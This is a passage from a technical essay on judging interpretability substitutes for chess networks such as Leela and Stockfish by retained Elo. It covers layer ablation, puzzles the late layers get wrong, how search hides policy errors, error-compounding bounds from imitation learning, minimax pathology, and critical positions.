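The same damage leaves between 54% and 81% of the strength. The loss in Elo points varies less. It ranges from 598 to 684, except in the tournament with randomly drawn moves, and each Lichess rating has a margin of ±45. The share varies more because the floor ranges from 351 in the tournament to 817 in bullet, the fastest kind of game. When moves are drawn at random, even the intact network often plays a poor one, which narrows the gap between it and the damaged network.

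None of these percentages measures how much of the network an explanation covers, because removing a layer is an ablation and involves no claim about what the layer does. The 14 layers that still run are no better understood than before. Someone who understood nothing about Leela could delete its last layer and report a retained share of 69%.

The ratings provide a scale for a later test. A substitute for the last layer of this network should rate between 1670, the rating without the layer, and 2268, the rating with it. A rating of 1969 would mean that the substitute had recovered half of the layer's contribution. Such tests are also practical, since the tournaments took one to three days on a workstation with two graphics cards.

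Some of the 598 points may reflect a mismatch in format instead of missing chess knowledge, because training fitted the policy head to the output of all 15 layers. Language-model researchers sometimes train a small map that converts an earlier layer's output into the form the head expects. Sandmann and colleagues avoided this because such a map learns to copy the final output, and they wanted to know where the earlier layers' outputs differ from it. When they varied one detail of the conversion, the constant terms in the rescaling steps, the share of puzzles solved changed by at most 2.7 percentage points at any depth.

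### Puzzles that the last layers get wrong

The network's top move can change a lot from layer to layer. In one puzzle, the winning move, a knight sacrifice on g3, is the top move after seven layers, with a probability of 27%. After ten and eleven layers, the top move is a check that loses the queen, and after thirteen it is a quiet rook move. The full network gives the sacrifice a probability of 88%.

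The full network solves 88.6% of a set of 10,000 puzzles without search. Sandmann and colleagues found that earlier layers had the right answer to many of the puzzles it fails, which they call *forgotten puzzles*. From a larger collection, they selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The full network solved 23,601 of these, and another 8,648 were forgotten puzzles.

In 87% of these puzzles the forgotten solution includes a sacrifice, and nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. In 68% of the puzzles the network instead plays a move that is neither a capture nor a check.

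Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a failure to calculate these positions could explain the forgotten puzzles. Earlier research had identified a connection in one attention head that carries information from the square of the player's second move in the solution back to the square of the first. In 62% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection lowered the odds of the correct move more than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together, so the network was still using information about the later move. In 63% of the puzzles, the correct move was still ranked first after the last attention module, so the change usually happened in the final MLP.

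They attribute this to a learned bias toward safe play in the late layers, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they added a fixed vector to the activations after the fourteenth layer, in a direction that makes the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Of the 10,000 puzzles, the network then solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%. Random vectors helped much less.

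The safety vector probably does more than make the network capture and check more often. Such moves are usually right in a puzzle, and nearly all forgotten solutions begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues therefore measured how closely each of 31 chess concepts tracks these kinds of moves, and whether that predicts how well steering with the concept works. It predicts part of the effect, but three of their four safety concepts worked clearly better than predicted.

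Lin and colleagues' example, from a different Leela network, fits this account. That network also undervalued an immediate checkmate because of a feature connected with its own defence.

A researcher could test how much the explanation covers by replacing the last layer with a fixed push towards safe moves, playing a tournament, and seeing where the rating falls between 1670 and 2268. If it stayed near 1670, the preference for safety would be real but only a small part of what the layer contributes. This can't be determined from the puzzle results, because puzzles are chosen for their striking solutions, and a less cautious network might do worse in ordinary games.

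The forgotten puzzles also show why a test on selected positions can't replace a match. Without its last layer, the network finds the first move of 44% of the forgotten puzzles, while the intact network finds none by definition. A researcher who tested only these positions would conclude that removing the layer improves the network, although doing so lowers its rating by about 600 Elo.

### How search repairs the missing layer

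Sandmann and colleagues also ran the puzzles with Leela's search turned on, comparing the normal engine with a version that took its policy from the first 14 layers but kept the full network's value output. The columns show the share of puzzles in which each engine played the correct first move.

| Search limit in positions | Forgotten, full policy | Forgotten, 14-layer policy | Solved, full policy | Solved, 14-layer policy |
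|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 100% | 99.97% |

With a limit of one position, the engine just plays its policy's top move, and the two versions differ by 23 percentage points on the solved puzzles. With eight positions, the gap is below two points. With 800, both versions solve nearly all the puzzles, including the forgotten ones.

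This is the most direct evidence so far that search can hide a defect in the policy. It also suggests that the loss of 598 points would shrink considerably in play with search, though nobody has measured by how much. The puzzles probably overstate how well search corrects the policy. Each has one move that is much better than the rest, so its value stands out as soon as the search tries it, while the candidate moves in an ordinary position are often close in value. The engine's value output was also intact. A substitute in the shared body of the network would damage both the policy and the value, leaving the search with less reliable values for correcting the policy.

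The search results also help to rule out another explanation for the forgotten puzzles, that training on the search's output taught Leela's policy to avoid these sacrifices. The policy is trained to match how the search divides its visits. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search with the settings used in training, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. Had these positions come up in training, they would have pushed the policy towards the right answer.

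### A readable evaluation inside Stockfish

Of the programs that have played rated games at superhuman strength, Stockfish comes closest to a readable substitute. Its search compares lines of play using an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. For years people wrote this function by hand. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023) lists its 13 parts, including material, king safety, passed pawns and mobility. The function adds these parts together, and each has its own readable rules. Mobility, for example, counts the safe squares a piece can move to.

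In August 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network for the same job. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports that this immediately added 80 Elo and that the gain has grown since. By the Elo formula, an 80-point gap means the version with the hand-written function would score about 39% against the version with the network.

The later growth is harder to quantify. In the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 8, which still had a hand-written evaluation, by roughly 350 to 520 points. But the developers also improved the search over those nine years, so the difference can't be attributed to the evaluation alone. Measuring the evaluation's share would require running both evaluations in the same version of the search.

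The comparison resembles a retained-Elo test in most respects. The two evaluations take the same input, return the same kind of output and work inside the same engine, and one of them is readable. But the readable function is not an explanation of the network, because people wrote it from their own knowledge of chess before this network existed.

If someone treated it as an explanation anyway, it would score 89% in the earlier illustration, where the full engine is rated 3600 and the best human 2850. A loss of 80 points leaves the engine at 3520, which keeps 89% of its margin over the best human. The score is high because Stockfish's search is strong enough to play far above human level with either evaluation. A substitute for one component of a strong engine can therefore retain most of the engine's strength while computing something quite different from the original.

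The 80 points probably also understate the difference between the two functions. The network takes longer to compute, which slows the search slightly, so the gap should be somewhat larger in a match with equal numbers of evaluations than in one with equal time. Draws between strong engines also reduce the measured gap. The functions differ in kind as well, because the network can recognise certain threats from the position alone, while the hand-written version relies on the search to find them.

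Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, report a similar gap in Chinese chess. Their engine's hand-written evaluation gave each kind of piece a fixed value on each square. They replaced it with a network of about 0.6 megabytes, of the same type as Stockfish's, and trained the network on data generated with the hand-written evaluation. The new version won 65% of its games against the old one, a gain of about 100 Elo. So even when people can read the function that produced a network's training data, that function may not account for how well the network plays.

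The same study of Stockfish's concepts contains a better candidate for a substitute, a linear formula that predicts the network's evaluation from the hand-written concepts. McGrath and colleagues did the same for AlphaZero. The formula's weights are fitted to the network rather than chosen by programmers, so unlike the old evaluation, it describes the network's output, as roughly a weighted sum of known concepts. Stockfish could run on the formula in place of the network, with the same number of evaluations per move. The old hand-written evaluation would set a natural minimum for the formula's playing strength, since a formula fitted to the network ought to beat one written without it.

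## How small value errors become large losses of strength

A formula fitted to a chess network might predict its evaluations to within a percentage point or two in almost every position and still play much worse than the network. A player makes about 40 moves in a typical game, and each move can lose a little expected score. The drop in Elo depends on how these losses add up and on how often a wrong evaluation leads to a wrong move.

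### Adding up what each move gives away

Suppose an altered network plays a fixed opponent. For a position s in which the network is to move, let V(s) be the expected score if the intact network plays the rest of the game. Let Q(s, a) be the expected score if the player first makes move a and the intact network takes over after that. The move then gives away

g(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a)

The altered network's total loss of expected score is the sum of what its moves give away, averaged over its own games:

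intact score − altered score = E[g(s₁, a₁) + g(s₂, a₂) + … + g(s_T, a_T)]

This equation, the *performance difference lemma*, is exact. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for tasks with no fixed end, where later rewards count for less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) gives a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps. This version suits games better because one can pad a short game with moves that change nothing.

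*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a short proof. Let the altered network play the first k moves and the intact network finish the game. When k = 0, the average score is the intact network's. Raising k by one gives the altered network one more move, which lowers the average score by exactly the value lost on that move. Once the altered network plays every move, the score has fallen by the sum of these losses. The opponent's replies need no separate term because V and Q already average over them.

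If the opponent is a copy of the intact network, the intact network's expected score is 0.50. If the altered network loses an average of 0.005 of expected score per move over 40 moves, it loses 0.20 in total and scores 0.30. The Elo difference is 400 × log₁₀(0.30/0.70), or −147.

A loss of 0.005 in winning chances is hard to notice on the board. Ruoss and colleagues converted Stockfish's evaluations into winning chances with a standard formula from Lichess. By that formula, 0.005 in a level position is worth about a twentieth of a pawn.

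| Given away per move | Score after 40 moves | Elo lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.46 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 0.40 | 70 |
| 0.005 | 0.30 | 147 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 382 |

Doubling the loss per move from 0.005 to 0.01 more than doubles the Elo lost, because the same drop in expected score takes away more Elo when the score is already lopsided. In this example, the average loss can't exceed 0.0125 per move, because the altered network starts with an expected score of 0.50 and can't lose more than that over 40 moves.

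Some moves have a negative g. The intact network isn't perfect, so an altered one sometimes plays a better move, as Leela did without its last layer in the forgotten puzzles. These gains offset part of the loss.

Measuring g directly would mean playing thousands of games from each position. A shortcut is to use a strong engine to evaluate the position after every legal move, as Ruoss and colleagues did with Stockfish at 50 milliseconds per move. But the engine's values assume strong play by both sides, so they only approximate what a particular network would score against a particular opponent.

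### When a wrong value leads to a wrong move

In value play, the program picks the move with the highest estimate. If a substitute raises every estimate by the same amount, such as 0.1, the order stays the same and the program plays exactly as before, even though the substitute would score badly on a test of prediction error.

Lowering all the network's estimates by the same amount can still change the chosen move if the program compares them with a value that doesn't come from the network. When a move would repeat the position for the third time, which draws the game, the program of Ruoss and colleagues sets its value to exactly 0.5. Suppose the best alternative is worth 0.53, but a substitute lowers all the network's estimates by 0.05. The alternative's estimate falls to 0.48, so the program takes the draw.

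Otherwise, an error makes the program prefer move B to a better move A only if

error(B) − error(A) > value(A) − value(B)

The program picks the worse move when its errors favor that move by more than the gap in value between the two moves. Suppose move A is worth 0.50 and move B is worth 0.47. If the program underestimates A and overestimates B by 0.01 each, A stays ahead by 0.49 to 0.48. If each error is 0.02, B comes out ahead by 0.49 to 0.48. The program then plays B and loses 0.03 in value, the full gap between the moves.

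If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, a single move can lose at most 2ε of value and a game of T moves at most 2εT. Kakade and Langford quote the equivalent bound for tasks without a fixed end. In the worst case, errors of 0.0025 could lose 0.20 over 40 moves. But this would require the errors to be in the most harmful direction in every position, and the gap in value between the best move and the chosen one to be just small enough for the errors to overcome.

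Small value errors can also cause no loss at all. Kandemir's *Conservative Policy Iteration* shows that choosing the highest estimate is exactly optimal if the largest error is below a threshold set by the distance between the best policy and the next best. This threshold would be tiny in chess because so many moves are nearly equal, but confusing nearly equal moves also does little harm.

The errors that weaken play are in between. Suppose the program has two reasonable moves, and its estimate of each move's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02.

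| Gap between the moves | Chance of picking the worse one | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 47% | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 36% | 0.0036 |
| 0.02 | 24% | 0.0048 |
| 0.04 | 8% | 0.0031 |
| 0.10 | 0.02% | 0.00002 |

The average loss is greatest when the gap is about as large as a typical error. It is then close to 0.005, the rate that lowered strength by 147 Elo. A substitute with a typical error of two percentage points could therefore lose about 147 Elo if most positions offered a choice with a gap near that size.

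Policy play has a different weakness, because two moves with similar policy probabilities can differ greatly in value. In the earlier position with a checkmate on h7, Leela gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, so their raw scores differed by only 0.22, the natural logarithm of 35.8/28.8. A substitute that raised the mating move's score relative to the capture's by slightly more than 0.22 would play the checkmate. In a position where the better move is only just ahead, a shift of the same size toward a worse move could lose the game.

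### Why the program picks overrated moves

Value errors reduce playing strength more when the program has more moves to choose from. A move is more likely to rank highest if the network overestimates its value, so the estimate for the move the program picks is probably too high.

If 20 legal moves are all truly worth 0.50 and the errors are the same as before, the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.537. Choosing that move does no harm, because the moves are equally good, but the program will evaluate a level position as favorable to itself.

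Now suppose one move is worth 0.50 and the other 19 are each worth 0.46. With a single rival at 0.46, the program picked the wrong move 8% of the time. With 19 rivals and an equally accurate evaluator, it picks a wrong move 44% of the time, because any rival can be overestimated enough to look best. The average loss rises from 0.003 to 0.018.

This calculation overstates the effect in real chess because it treats the errors as independent. The positions after two different moves share most of their pieces, so the network's errors on them will often be similar. The shared part of the error cancels when the moves are compared, so only the part that differs between moves can change which one is chosen.

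One of the games published by Ruoss and colleagues contains an example of such a choice. Their searchless network, playing Black, strongly favoured giving up a rook for a knight on b4 and evaluated Black's position as better. Stockfish chose another move and evaluated White's position as better, and the chess masters who reviewed the game agreed with Stockfish. The network had overestimated the position after the sacrifice, and on the very next move its evaluation reversed to match Stockfish's.

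Errors that follow a pattern reduce strength more than random ones because the program keeps choosing moves that lead to the positions it overrates. Suppose a substitute overrates every position with an attack on the enemy king by 0.05 and is otherwise perfect. If a tenth of the positions in a test set contain such an attack and the true values have a standard deviation of 0.3, the substitute has an average error of 0.005 and explains more than 99% of the variance in the true values.

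With this substitute, the program plays an attacking move whenever the best quiet move is less than 0.05 better. If the gaps in those positions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, each such choice loses 0.025 on average. Eight such choices in a game lose 0.20, or 147 Elo against an equal opponent. The program also reaches attacking positions much more often than they occur in the test set, because it keeps choosing moves that lead to them.

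The masters who reviewed the games of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network described a similar tendency. They said it played aggressively, often gave up pieces for long-term chances, and preferred moves that set the opponent difficult problems even when they weren't objectively best. In most of its losses to bots, a single tactical blunder decided the game, a pattern the next section examines. In one game, its bishop took a pawn on h3 and was lost to a pawn move. These observations are consistent with a bias in the network's values, but they come from selected games and don't isolate one.

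### Positions of the substitute's own making

The lemma averages over the positions that the altered network reaches. A researcher who tests a substitute on the intact network's games averages over different positions and may get a much smaller loss. Kakade and Langford call this a *measure mismatch*. The average over the old player's positions approximates the effect of a small change in how a player chooses its moves well, but the effect of a complete change depends on the new player's positions, including those that the old player rarely visited.

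The change in positions can also make the errors larger. If a substitute is fitted to the intact network's games, its training data contains few of the positions that follow its own mistakes, so one mistake makes another more likely. Similarly, the training data for a substitute in a late layer contains few inputs with earlier substitutes' errors. This is usually called *distribution shift*.

As an extreme example, Tan and Watkinson Medina argue that a Chinese chess engine trained only on level positions would throw away two rooks and still evaluate the game as equal. Grandmasters rarely leave two rooks to be captured, so their games contain few positions from which a network could learn how bad this is. Tan and Watkinson Medina therefore generated training positions by trying every legal move in each recorded position, and they recommend that at least 40% of the data be materially unbalanced.

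Ruoss and colleagues' 9-million-parameter network had a blitz rating of 2054 against bots, but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces move the same way but those behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. Lichess rates the variant separately, so the 515-point difference is only a rough measure of the lost strength.

The way training positions are sampled also affects accuracy. One network was trained on positions drawn as often as they occur in real games, so common openings were repeated many times. Another was trained with each distinct position equally likely to be drawn. The first chose Stockfish's best move in 48.2% of test positions and the second in 63.0%. The test set also counted each position once, which favours the second method, but the gap on puzzles was even larger, at 49.9% against 83.3%. A faithful sample of the original's games may therefore be a poor choice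 for fitting a substitute.

### How fast the errors of an imitator grow

A substitute fitted to copy a network is a case of *imitation learning*, in which a program learns a task from an expert's examples. Researchers in this field have worked out how badly such errors can compound. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the bound on an imitator's loss grows with the square of the length of the task. As Ross and colleagues write it,

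extra cost ≤ T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, each of which can carry a penalty between 0 and 1, and ε is the chance that the imitator departs from the expert's choice, averaged over the situations in the expert's runs. In the worst case, one mistake takes the imitator somewhere unfamiliar, and it then receives the full penalty at every remaining step. The number of chances for a first mistake and the number of steps after it both grow with T, which is why T is squared.

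Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction in which this nearly happens. A program predicts each item from the one before it and errs with probability ε when it has the correct previous item. In use, it has to rely on its own previous prediction, so a mistake makes the following answers wrong until another mistake happens to set them right. The expected number of wrong answers is

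T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

With T = 40 and ε = 0.01, the program makes 6.4 errors. It would make 0.4 if it were always given the correct previous item.

Chess has a milder worst case because the game is scored only once, at the end. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound as roughly R × T × ε, where R is the range of the total reward. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T and the bound is quadratic in T. In a chess game R is 1, so the bound is linear in the number of moves.

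A copy that chooses a different move from the intact network in 1% of positions still plays the same 40 moves in 67% of games, and in those games it scores what the intact network would have scored. In each of the other 33% it can lose at most one point, so the average loss is at most 0.33 points per game, slightly below the bound of 0.40.

But this bound soon becomes useless. A copy that chooses a different move in 10% of positions makes at least one different move in 98.5% of games, and the bound is 4 points, although a game is worth only 1. Real networks disagree more often than that. The better network in the sampling comparison disagreed with Stockfish's first choice in 37% of positions, yet networks of this kind play well, because most of the moves they choose instead are nearly as good.

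Ross and colleagues give a more useful linear bound, u × T × ε. Here ε is the rate of disagreement in the imitator's own games, and u is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the expert takes over right afterwards. In tasks where the expert quickly recovers, such as steering back to the middle of a road, u is small and doesn't grow with T. In chess, u can be close to 1, since even a perfect player can't save a game after losing the queen for nothing. The worst-case bound has the same problem as before, and only the average loss from the mistakes can give a realistic figure.

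The DAgger algorithm reduces distribution shift during training. The imitator plays, the expert marks the right choice in each situation that came up, and the imitator trains on all the data collected so far. Repeating this adds the situations that the imitator's mistakes create to the training data. In a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. The same procedure suits substitutes well because the intact network can serve as the expert in any position with very little compute. A researcher could let the altered network play, run the intact network on the resulting positions, and refit the substitute to the component's true outputs.

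Foster and colleagues dispute how much this kind of interaction is needed. They trained imitators with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use. They proved that the number of expert runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't have to grow with the length of the task if the total payoff has a fixed range and the class of models isn't too complex, for example because the model uses the same parameters at every step. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. Quadratic growth therefore occurs only with some methods and tasks.

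Their analysis assumes that some setting of the imitator's parameters reproduces the expert exactly, although they expect the analysis to extend to other cases. This assumption usually fails for a readable substitute. A decision tree with four questions can't match most neurons perfectly, and more examples won't remove the remaining error.

### Search can repair errors or magnify them

If a search averages the values of 100 positions whose independent errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the average has an error of about 0.002. Looking further ahead also replaces some estimates with facts, such as a checkmate or a captured queen. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, cites several studies in which deeper search was associated with better play.

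Search does not remove errors that the searched positions share. In the first section's game against Stockfish, Leela held a *fortress*, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers report that for more than 100 moves, Stockfish's evaluation stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. The fortress was still standing in nearly all the positions Stockfish searched, and the evaluation function misjudged them all in the same way.

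Search can even make errors larger. Engines such as Stockfish use *minimax*, which assumes that each side picks its best move and passes that move's value up the tree. Each pick favours overrated positions, as in value play, and a deep search makes many picks.

A simple game shows when small value errors matter. Every position is either won or lost for player A, and the player to move always has two moves. An evaluator misjudges each position with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. We want to know how often minimax misjudges a position with B to move when it looks two moves ahead, one by each side.

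| | Won positions misjudged | Lost positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 10% | 10% |
| Search, when every move keeps the result | 2% | 4% |
| Search, when a player who can win has only one winning move | 17% | 17% |

The last row works as follows. If A is to move and has one winning move, the search scores the position as lost when the evaluator is wrong about the winning move and right about the other, which happens in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of cases. If A is to move in a lost position, the search scores it as won when the evaluator is wrong about either move, which happens in 19% of cases. The same reasoning for B's move one level up gives an error rate of about 17% in both cases, so looking ahead has made the evaluations worse than the evaluator's own 10%.

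Beal, Nau and Pearl discovered this effect in the early 1980s and called it *pathology*. In the artificial board-splitting games they used, deeper minimax searches led to worse decisions. A later analysis by Nau and colleagues found pathology most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation that takes only a few distinct values. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reviews both lines of work.

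This pathology is mostly absent from real games because neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead two moves later, so the search has many good moves to choose from and misjudging one position rarely matters. *Research Re* warns that deeper minimax doesn't work very well without a strong correlation between a position's value and the values of the positions that follow it. However, Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some parts of chess.

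Deeper search also benefits from wins that appear early in the tree. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran one program with two evaluation functions. Deeper search made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the end of the game, but not when it recognised wins at various depths. A substitute that no longer recognises simple winning positions could therefore lose some of the benefit of search as well as evaluate those positions wrongly.

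More search can also worsen decisions when the search averages values, as Leela's does, instead of using minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games with an adjustable *critical rate*, the chance that a move other than the best one throws away the win. They ran a common averaging search on 500 games per setting, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse in every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the search spread its visits widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

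They also proved that it can happen with a perfect evaluator. If the search explores very evenly, it fills the tree level by level. Far enough down, the positions that follow a winning move contain almost the same share of wins as those that follow a losing move, so their averages no longer distinguish the two moves.

Leela's search explores unevenly because the policy directs most visits to a few plausible moves. This should protect it from the effect, though Nguyen and Ramanujan didn't test a search with a learned policy or look for the effect in real games. A substitute that made the policy much flatter would weaken the protection. The altered network might then gain less from extra search than the intact one, so its loss in Elo could grow with the search budget. Matches at several budgets would test this.

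### Accuracy and Elo in trained networks

Comparisons between whole networks give some idea of how much a small loss of accuracy lowers Elo. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks on the same million games. The first learned the value of every legal move, the second the value of each position, and the third only Stockfish's top move. The table below also includes the small networks of Monroe and colleagues that differed mainly in how they represented the board's geometry. Accuracy is the share of test positions in which a network picked the reference move.

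| Network | Accuracy | Elo relative to the weakest design |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruoss and colleagues** | | |
| Value of every move | 63.0% | +492 |
| Value of each position | 58.5% | +257 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 0 |
| **Monroe and colleagues** | | |
| Adaptive geometry | 58.5% | +83 |
| Fixed geometry based on distances | 57.5% | +40 |
| Adaptive geometry, one third fewer parameters | 57.0% | −4 |
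| A separate label for each square | 56.6% | 0 |

The two groups used different reference moves, so their accuracies aren't comparable, but the differences within each group are informative. In the first group, a difference of 1.8 percentage points in accuracy corresponded to a difference of 257 Elo. In the second, 1.9 points corresponded to only 83 Elo. The accuracy of the second group's value outputs varied even less, from 88.7% to 89.0%.

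Accuracy predicts Elo poorly because it measures how often a network misses the reference move but not how much expected score it loses with each miss. Suppose two players each miss the best move 16 times in a 40-move game. The first loses 0.01 of expected score per miss, so it scores 0.34 against a player that loses none, a deficit of 115 Elo. The second loses 0.02 per miss and scores 0.18 against the same opponent, a deficit of 263 Elo.

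This probably explains much of the difference between Ruoss and colleagues' two weaker networks. The one trained only on best moves never learned which of the other moves were nearly as good and which were blunders. Its ranking of all legal moves had a rank correlation of 0.12 with Stockfish's, compared with 0.22 for the network trained on position values. Ruoss and colleagues suspect training on Stockfish's whole distribution over moves would largely close the gap.

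The same pattern appeared earlier in Go. DeepMind reported in its 2016 AlphaGo paper that small improvements in predicting expert moves led to large improvements in playing strength. In its 2017 AlphaGo Zero paper, DeepMind found that a network trained purely by self-play predicted human professionals' moves less accurately than one trained on their games, yet played much better.

### When errors do not compound

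Many differences between two players' moves don't affect playing strength. Suppose the intact network would develop the knight and then the bishop, and the altered network plays the same moves in the opposite order. Both often reach the same position. A test of accuracy counts two errors, but by the lemma the moves lose no value in total.

Errors also matter less once the game is nearly decided. By the Lichess formula, losing a pawn lowers a player's expected score by about 0.09 in a level position, but by about 0.01 when the player is ten pawns ahead. The drop is also small for a player who is hopelessly behind, because their expected score is already near zero.

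A winning player can still waste its advantage by failing to make progress, as Ruoss and colleagues' network sometimes did. Each aimless move loses little value, but a longer game gives the player more chances to blunder.

The loss of strength also depends on the opponent. If the intact network beats the opponent from almost any reasonable position, V stays close to 1 after a small mistake. A stronger opponent turns the same mistake into a loss more often. The altered network may therefore score nearly as well as the intact one against weak opponents, yet lose heavily when the two play each other.

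## Whether superhuman strength lies in a few critical positions

An altered network can lose 0.20 of expected score per game either by playing every move slightly worse than the intact network or by playing nearly every move just as well and occasionally making a large mistake. Both versions get the same Elo rating, but a better explanation would have to correct different errors in each case. If a superhuman network's advantage comes mainly from rare positions, a substitute could match it almost everywhere and still lack its superhuman strength.

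### What makes a position critical

The *stakes* of a position are how much expected score depends on the choice of move. Let Q₁ be the value of the best legal move, Q₂ the value of the second-best and Qₙ the value of the worst. There are three natural ways to turn stakes into a number:

- Q₁ − Q₂, the least a player can lose by missing the best move
- Q₁ − Qₙ, the most a player can lose with one move
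- Q₁ − Q(a), what a particular player loses by choosing move a

They give very different results in these four invented positions.

| Position | Q₁ − Q₂ | Q₁ − Qₙ | Average loss of a club player |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent has just taken a queen, and one move takes back | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Quiet middlegame | 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| One well-hidden move holds the draw | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
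| Hopelessly lost endgame | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

Recapturing a queen has very high stakes, because a player who doesn't will almost certainly lose. But everyone finds the move, so it gives no player an advantage over another.

A *critical position* here is one where the best move is much better than the second-best. This selects far fewer positions than comparing the best move with the worst, which is a poor filter in chess because a player can give away the queen for nothing in almost any undecided position, making that gap large nearly everywhere. But the gap to the second-best move also misses some positions where a mistake is easy. If two moves are equally good and the other thirty lose, the gap is zero, although a careless player could easily lose.

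A difficult position is one where players often miss the best move, but it is not necessarily critical. Grandmasters may disagree about which of two squares a bishop should retreat to, but if the choice is worth 0.005, getting it wrong hardly matters.

A critical position is also different from an undecided one. The outcome is wide open at the start of a game, yet many first moves are about equally good. Conversely, a player may have one move that forces checkmate and lose after any other. A good evaluator scores that position as a near-certain win, even though the result depends on the next move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) faced this problem in *Beyond Search-Imitation* when they trained a Leela network by self-play. They made its choice of moves more random where its value output indicated an uncertain result and less random where it indicated a settled one. They point out that this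 tracks uncertainty about the outcome, not how much the move matters, so the network also plays its top move in the occasional settled position where a wrong choice would lose the game.

A tactical position, where the best play depends on forcing moves such as captures and checks, is not always critical. Missing a checkmate in one hardly matters if the player is a queen ahead and will win anyway. And a quiet position can be critical. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from AlphaZero's play in which most chess players would capture on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept its advantage.

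### Stakes times the difference in errors

Suppose a position has one good move and every other move costs the same amount k. If the weaker player misses the good move with probability e_w and the stronger player with probability e_s, then in this position

stronger player's advantage = k × (e_w − e_s)

For the recapture, k is about 0.45 but both error rates are zero, so the advantage is zero. If the weaker player misses the hidden drawing move 60% of the time and the stronger player 10% of the time, the advantage is 0.40 × 0.50, or 0.20. If both miss it 90% of the time, the advantage is again zero, even though the position is critical and difficult.

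When wrong moves differ in cost, the advantage is the difference between the average values of the two players' moves:

advantage = Σ (p_s(a) − p_w(a)) × Q(a)

Here p_s(a) and p_w(a) are the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker player choose move a. Adding this up over the positions of a game, as in the previous section, gives the total difference in expected score.

### What an average hides

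Compare two altered networks that each lose 0.005 of expected score per move.

| | Rare large errors | Constant small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from the intact network's | 1% | 100% |
| Loss on each of those moves | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Average loss per move | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Loss over 40 moves | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Against an opponent as strong as the intact network, both networks lose about 147 Elo. But the network with rare errors agrees with the original 99% of the time, so a researcher who compared them on 100 positions would have a 37% chance of seeing no disagreement.

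Rare errors can also have little effect on prediction loss. Suppose a substitute halves the policy's probability for the right move in 1% of positions, enough to rank a losing move first, and leaves the policy unchanged elsewhere. The average loss rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or 0.007 nats. If the intact network has a policy loss of 0.33 and the ablated one 2, the substitute recovers 99.6% of the loss.

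### Concentrated and diffuse advantage

A strong player's advantage may be concentrated in a few positions. With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss. A player who loses from a drawn position must have made at least one move that turned the draw into a loss. Games between good players contain few such moves, and most of the others don't change the result. The record of Ruoss and colleagues' largest network is consistent with this, since it lost most of its games against bots through a single tactical blunder. If the advantage is concentrated in this way, a substitute could play 39 of its 40 moves as well as the original network and lose because of the other one.

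The alternative is that the advantage is *diffuse*, meaning the stronger player does slightly better on a large share of its moves. A player whose pieces stand a little worse after each exchange eventually has to find one saving move after another, and sooner or later misses one. If we score moves by their perfect-play values, we attribute the whole loss to that critical miss and none of it to the earlier moves that made it likely, which is where the stronger player gained its advantage.

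The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a move's value. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes a player choosing between two moves that both keep a theoretical draw, one of which sets the opponent much harder problems. The paper notes that choosing the move that is easier for the opponent could count as a kind of blunder, although its own analysis uses a stricter definition, under which a blunder must worsen the theoretical result. The broader definition is the right one for retained Elo, because Elo predicts results between real, imperfect players. Under that definition, whether the advantage lies in a few positions or is spread across many is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one pair of players to another.

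### Positions chosen because two players disagree

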